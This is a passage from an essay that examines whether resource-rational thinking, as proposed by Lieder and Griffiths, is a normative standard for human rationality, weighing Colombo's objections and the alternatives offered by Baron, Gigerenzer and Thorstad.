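- fix the goal, the expected environment, the limit and the rule for choosing answers before they see the data, with each person's limit measured in a separate task;
- include tasks where a simple rule of thumb and the optimal model predict clearly different behavior;
- change the payoffs, the environment or the limit, and predict how much behavior will change as well as in which direction;
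- choose the tasks by a rule announced in advance, and publish the failures;
- say beforehand which results would count against optimality and not merely call for another limit.

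## Whether resource-optimal thinking is how one ought to think

If people passed such a severe test, psychologists would know that people think about as well as their limits allow. It would not follow that people ought to think that way, which is the strongest claim that the word "normative" can make. The most natural argument for it has three premises:

1. Nobody ought to do what they can't do.
2. People can't meet standards that ignore their limits.
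3. Resource-rational thinking is the best that people can do.

The conclusion is that rationality requires people to be resource-rational, and nothing more.

### From "can" to "ought"

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the first premise with a case in which a ten-ton truck has pinned Abe to the ground and Beth is standing nearby. Beth can't lift the truck, so it seems wrong to say that she ought to, although she may well have a duty to call for help.

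The first premise may not apply to beliefs. In 1985 the philosophers Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argued that a person's evidence can support a belief they are unable to form. Suppose the evidence shows that Belinda's son committed a crime, but she finds the evidence too disturbing to assess. Many people would say she ought to believe he is guilty, though they may only mean that the evidence supports that belief. If so, the premise applies to things people do, such as looking for evidence or thinking for longer, but people can still grade the beliefs that result.

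The second premise is true but proves little. The philosopher John Pollock pointed out that a week can easily contain 300 decisions. With two options for each, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible plans for the week, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. Nobody can compare them all, but rationality might still require people to come as close to the ideal as they can.

But coming closer to the ideal can make a person worse off. Someone who inspected all seven gambles made the choice an unlimited chooser would make, but earned less after costs than someone who stopped at the first gamble worth $8. Cherniak, who calculated how long it would take to check 140 beliefs for consistency, likewise argued that people often have better things to do than keep their beliefs perfectly consistent.

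The third premise depends on what "can" means. Someone who doesn't know a safe's combination can open it in the sense that they are able to make the right turns of the dial, but in another sense they can't. A brain may likewise be able to run the best heuristic even though the person has no feasible way to find it. If "can" requires a feasible way to find it, the premise that rules out perfect rationality may also rule out resource rationality. Lieder and Griffiths come close to accepting this. Replying to a commentary by Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, they call it "an unattainably high ideal" to expect people always to trade effort against quality optimally.

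Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The first premise limits how much rationality can require of people, but it doesn't imply that rationality requires the most they can do. The person who took the first gamble worth $5 earned 71 cents less than the best program, but wasn't obviously irrational. On a common reading of Simon, satisficing is itself the standard of rational action, not a second-best substitute for optimizing. The argument needs a fourth premise, that people ought to do the best they can.

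Someone who rejects that premise has to say how much less than the best possible performance is enough. Cherniak required only that people sometimes remove some of their inconsistencies. The encyclopedia objects that a person who removed only a few of them, and only on one day of the week, would pass. Requiring the best possible performance avoids an arbitrary threshold, but only if there is a best. Pollock doubted that optimal plans exist in general, and recommended starting with a good enough plan and improving it bit by bit.

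### Where the standard could get its authority

Lieder and Griffiths are ambivalent about whether resource rationality is a norm. They write that it is a methodological device and was not "designed as a new standard of normativity". In the same article they call it "a more realistic normative standard" and propose that "cognitive bias" should mean a violation of resource rationality rather than of logic or probability theory. They partly reconcile the two positions by saying that the best heuristic can serve as a norm only after researchers have established people's limits empirically.

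In *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, Colombo (2020) accepts the method but not the norm. He asks why anyone is required to be resource-rational, and what counts as an error if they are. Lieder and Griffiths answer the first question that the norm gets its force from expected utility theory, since a resource-rational mind maximizes utility within the limits of what the agent can do. Colombo had already objected that the usual defenses of expected utility and probability don't obviously carry over to resource-rationality, and working through those defenses suggests that he is largely right.

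One defense of resource-optimal thinking, the Dutch book argument, fails because it rules out all beliefs that violate the laws of probability, while resource-optimal thinking permits some of them. The argument is that people with such beliefs will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. They will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for one that returns a dollar if it doesn't, so they will spend $1.20 and get back exactly $1. A resource-rational person may have some beliefs like these, because finding every inconsistency would take more effort than the losses justify.

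The argument from accuracy has the same difficulty. If the error of a belief is the squared difference between the confidence and the truth (1 or 0), this person's two beliefs have a total error of 0.52 whatever the weather. Being 50% confident of each would be consistent and certain to be more accurate, since the total error would be 0.50 whatever the weather. A better set of beliefs is easy to find when there are only two, but with 140 related beliefs the person may be unable to find one, even though it exists, and then the first premise of the original argument applies again.

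The long-run argument carries over better to resource-optimal thinking. Someone who always maximizes expected utility is likely to do well over many similar choices, and so is someone who uses the best heuristic thousands of times, for instance to judge distances. The argument gives less support to a method for deciding whom to marry, because the formula for the best mind averages over many possible lives and each person lives only one.

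A better defense might treat ways of thinking as options, as if you had to choose one of the methods your brain can run before the next ten years begin. In expected utility theory, each method is a prospect, with a probability for every outcome, including the time lost to thinking. If your preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's three conditions, you will pick the method with the highest expected utility, which is the resource-rational one. So anyone who accepts expected utility theory for ordinary choices has a reason to accept it for choosing how to think.

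This defense can show that a method is the best one to have without showing that each use of it is right. Skimming the terms and conditions may be the best policy for a lifetime of small purchases, but a person ought not to skim a contract after a friend has warned them about one of its clauses. A defender can add an exception for warnings, but every exception takes effort to remember and apply. The best method will therefore leave out some exceptions, including some that the person could have noticed at the time.

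Davis and Marcus raise a related objection, citing drunk and careless driving and people who die taking selfies. Lieder and Griffiths reply that a mechanism can be the best on average across a person's life and still fail in particular situations, so such examples can't refute resource rationality. This correctly defends the theory as an account of how the mind works, but it does little to excuse someone who drives drunk or carelessly.

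The imagined choice of a method resembles the choices that teachers and designers of decision aids actually make. Lieder and Griffiths want to teach people simple heuristics that suit their cognitive limits, in place of the rules of logic and probability. The resource-optimal standard needs much less philosophical support as a guide to what to teach than as a definition of rationality.

Colombo's second question, about what counts as an error, is still open. If even a resource-rational mind sometimes picks the wrong heuristic, a standard of rationality has to specify how far a person may fall short before they are irrational. Lieder and Griffiths suggest extending the theory to cover the choice of heuristics and judging people relative to their own goals, limits and environments, but they don't propose a threshold.

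### Which limits count

If every feature of a person counts as a limit, including moods and habits, then everyone is optimal, because nobody could have thought better than they did. Davis and Marcus say of this extreme version that "the claim is meaningless", because the brain's architecture constrains everything the brain does. If nothing counts as a limit, the standard is again that of a reasoner with unlimited resources, which nobody meets. Bounded optimality holds the machine fixed and lets the program vary, but learning changes the brain, so the boundary between machine and program is unclear in people.

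Taking a driver's tiredness into account can show that they should slow down, rather than excuse bad driving. Lieder and Griffiths treat limits as fixed when they derive the best heuristic, but add that exhaustion can change the limits enough to require a new analysis. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 meters in a second. If tiredness lengthens the driver's reaction time from one second to two, the car travels 56 meters before the driver brakes. The driver has to slow to 50 km/h to bring that distance back to 28 meters. A driver who stays at 100 is therefore not making the best use of a tired brain. Stopping to sleep would probably be even better than slowing down.

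But tiredness may also prevent drivers from noticing how tired they are. If that counts as a limit too, a driver who never thinks of stopping may be doing as well as possible at that moment. A judgment about whether someone did as well as their limits allowed therefore has to specify a time, and the criticism has to apply to an earlier one, such as when the driver set out after a night without sleep.

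Suppose a juror gives little weight to a witness with a foreign accent, although he would believe the same testimony from anyone else. He can evidently weigh testimony, so his prejudice belongs to the program, not the machine. He might reply that judging by accent saves effort. Even if it does, and even if accents carried slight information about honesty, the juror saves the effort while the defendant may be harmed by the mistake, and no fact about the juror's brain can settle how much the defendant's interests should count.

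The third case is an adult who never learned arithmetic and divides a restaurant bill badly. Lieder and Griffiths's two formulas can give different answers about whether her reasoning is optimal, but neither answer implies that she is to blame. One formula compares her with the best of the minds her brain could support. These include one that knows arithmetic, so she may fall short, though if there was no school where she grew up, even the best mind for her environment might not have learned it. The other formula considers only the heuristics she can use tonight, which don't include long division, so she may be using the best one available.

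The same question arises for memory. Davis and Marcus point to the method of loci, in which a person imagines placing the things to be remembered along a familiar route. Since training in such methods greatly improves recall, they argue that ordinary memory limits are not inevitable limits of the brain. Someone who has to remember something this afternoon is still limited by an untrained memory, though a year of practice could change that.

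The standard must also specify whether it uses the limits of a typical human or of the individual. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether Alice must draw a conclusion that is obvious to her but not to most people. Lieder and Griffiths choose individual limits because a memory strategy designed for someone who can hold seven items could be disastrous for someone who can hold four. This choice is clearly sensible for giving advice but awkward for comparing people, because Alice could then be less rational than a neighbor who makes the same mistake.

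A workable rule might be to hold fixed whatever the person could not reasonably have changed by the time in question. It gives plausible answers for all three people: the driver should have slept or stopped, the juror should have listened, and the adult without arithmetic did what she could. But deciding what someone could "reasonably" have changed requires a judgment about what they should have done, so facts about limits can't supply the whole standard.

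### Whose utility?

Lieder and Griffiths intend the utility function to represent the organism's goals, and the environments to be those to which it has adapted, including those in which it evolved. A person's own aims can differ from what helped their ancestors survive, and both can differ from the loss function a researcher writes down.

Suppose a walker glimpses a curved shape in the grass that has a 10% chance of being a snake. If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and missing a snake has a loss of 20, seeing a snake has an expected loss of 0.9 and seeing a stick has an expected loss of 2, so natural selection would favor seeing a snake. But if the walker is a biologist in thick boots who is counting snakes, both mistakes are equally bad, each with a loss of 1. For her purpose, seeing a snake has nine times the expected loss of seeing a stick (0.9 versus 0.1), even though it is better for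 survival.

A modeler's choice of loss has similar effects. The best answer for the remembered 24 cm line was 22 cm because the loss was squared error. Suppose instead that the person is cutting string to match the line, and each centimeter too short is nine times as bad as each centimeter too long. With the same memory, the best length to cut is about 23.8 cm.

Beliefs with few practical consequences are the most difficult for the theory. Lieder and Griffiths argue that the mind should form such beliefs with little effort, even if this makes them less accurate. For a person who values advancing human knowledge above all else, spending thousands of hours studying astrophysics can be resource-rational. For someone who doesn't care about such knowledge, the resource-rational way of thinking may lead to serious misconceptions about the universe. This is a reasonable view of how to spend one's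 time, but it doesn't show that the misconceptions are rational beliefs, because the person's evidence may still count against them.

### Three other standards

One alternative, which Baron favors, is to keep the ideal as a standard that nobody fully meets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with arithmetic, where the same axioms determine whether a sum is correct for children and adults, although a good teacher will teach the two groups differently. A child who says that seven times eight is 54 is wrong, however hard the child tried. In their early work, Simon and the statistician I. J. Good emphasized the effort it takes to maximize expected utility, but neither abandoned maximization as the standard.

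This approach keeps the measure clear, and it recognizes that a person can reason as well as possible and still be wrong. It works less well where the ideal itself is in doubt. *Rationality wars* (Hortal, 2025) reports that Kahneman, who had long treated logical coherence as the standard, later called it both too demanding, because nobody can achieve it, and too permissive, because it ignores things like regret.

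Gerd Gigerenzer's ecological rationality drops the ideal of optimal thinking and counts a heuristic as rational if it works in the environment where someone uses it. For example, one heuristic is to predict that a tennis player you recognize will beat one you don't. Gigerenzer found that this rule predicted the winner in about 70% of Wimbledon matches, though someone who recognizes all the players or none of them cannot use it. Pilots can also avoid a collision without calculating a trajectory, by diving away at once if an approaching plane stays in line with a scratch on the windshield.

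Such rules can fail in unusual cases. The recognition rule, for example, still favors a famous player who has just been injured on court. Monitoring every rule for exceptions, or needing a separate rule for every task, might use up much of the effort that the rules save. Judging whether a rule works also requires a measure of success, which again raises the question of whose utility counts. Lieder and Griffiths describe their theory as a non-standard version of ecological rationality. It compares heuristics with the best one available, so it can show that a rule that works fairly well is still a poor choice.

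A third approach is to judge the process of inquiry. Thorstad (2024), in *Inquiry under bounds*, follows Simon in asking how people should go about deciding what to believe, prefer or intend before asking what those attitudes should be. He opposes the view he calls the Standard Picture, that rationality consists entirely of coherence or consistency. The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)* sets out the central principle that inquiry is an activity, and an act is right if it promotes the most value. Thorstad combines this with an account of rationality as responding to reasons and a reading of "ought" that depends on the information available.

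According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, Thorstad holds that purely epistemic norms apply to beliefs but not to inquiry. This helps with the person who has no interest in astronomy. They may have been right not to investigate, because they had better things to do, even if the evidence doesn't support their belief. These judgments don't conflict, because one is about the inquiry and the other is about the belief. Thorstad's view also fits the principle that nobody ought to do the impossible, which applies most naturally to things people do, such as looking, checking and calculating.

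This view still has to say what is valuable, and it includes the demanding premise that the right act is the best one. *Why Bounded Rationality (in Epistemology)?* (Thorstad, 2023) reports that critics of bounded rationality also complain that such theories depend too much on context, convention or ordinary language. Thorstad (2024) distinguishes two readings of the dispute with ideal theories: a weak one, on which bounded and ideal rationality are compatible kinds of assessment, and a strong one, on which they are rival accounts of rationality itself. The weak reading fits the arithmetic example well, since a wrong answer can still be a sensible attempt. Colombo's objection matters most on the strong reading, because only then does the bounded standard have to replace the ideal one.

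### When the mind moves the wrong way

Limited cognitive resources can readily explain why people respond too little to evidence, but Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues challenged Lieder and Griffiths with cases where people change their beliefs in the wrong direction. One is belief polarization. In a 1975 experiment, people who believed that Jesus was the Son of God read a fabricated news article about newly discovered letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted that he was not. Those who rejected the article did not change their belief, while those who accepted it as true came to believe more strongly that Jesus was the Son of God.

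Lieder and Griffiths replied that several rational analyses of polarization already exist. Mandelbaum and colleagues had objected to such analyses before this reply. The models they discuss assume that people distrust the source of unwelcome evidence, but these readers had accepted the article.

The result is possible under Bayes' rule. If someone gives a belief odds of 9 to 1, and thinks such letters are twice as likely to turn up if the belief is true as if it is false (perhaps as a test of faith), the odds should rise to 18 to 1. But the increase comes entirely from that assumption, not from a limit on memory or computation. Mandelbaum and colleagues prefer an explanation from dissonance theory, in which people protect beliefs that are central to their identity. A modeler could add the comfort of such beliefs to the utility function and call the change optimal. The change might even be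 good for the person, but that wouldn't make the letters a better reason to believe.

Their other case is a heavy box that feels heavier when lifted alone than when lifted together with two light ones. This is a version of the size-weight illusion, in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. Lieder and Griffiths's model can produce the effect, given suitable expectations about volume and density, but it treats the two lifts as separate problems and leaves out people's knowledge that the heavy box is one of the three. An estimate that used this knowledge could never put the group's weight below the single box's.

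Whether ignoring it is a failure depends on whether the system that produces feelings of weight has access to such facts, which the model leaves open. People also don't have to believe what they feel. Someone can feel that the single box is heavier and know that it isn't.

### Perception and choice

People don't choose how heavy a box feels or whether they remember a 24 cm line as shorter than it was. If "ought" applies only to what people can control, it doesn't apply to percepts, and calling a percept resource-rational can't mean that the person did what they should.

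"Ought" has another sense, in which a clock ought to keep good time. A visual system can work as it ought to in this sense without anyone choosing anything, but only if it has a function. Lieder and Griffiths say they attribute functions to the mind purely as a methodological device, and that purposes and functions have no physical reality. If so, we can't derive how perception ought to work from their theory alone. One could take the function from natural selection or from the person's own aims, but for the biologist counting snakes these give opposite answers.

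People do control much of what surrounds perception. They can look again, turn on a light, put on their glasses or refuse to trust a feeling they know is an illusion. "Ought" applies to these actions in the ordinary way, and the time and effort each one takes is relevant to whether a person ought to do it. Drawing the line 22 cm long may be the best that memory allows, but someone cutting a shelf to that length ought to use a tape measure.
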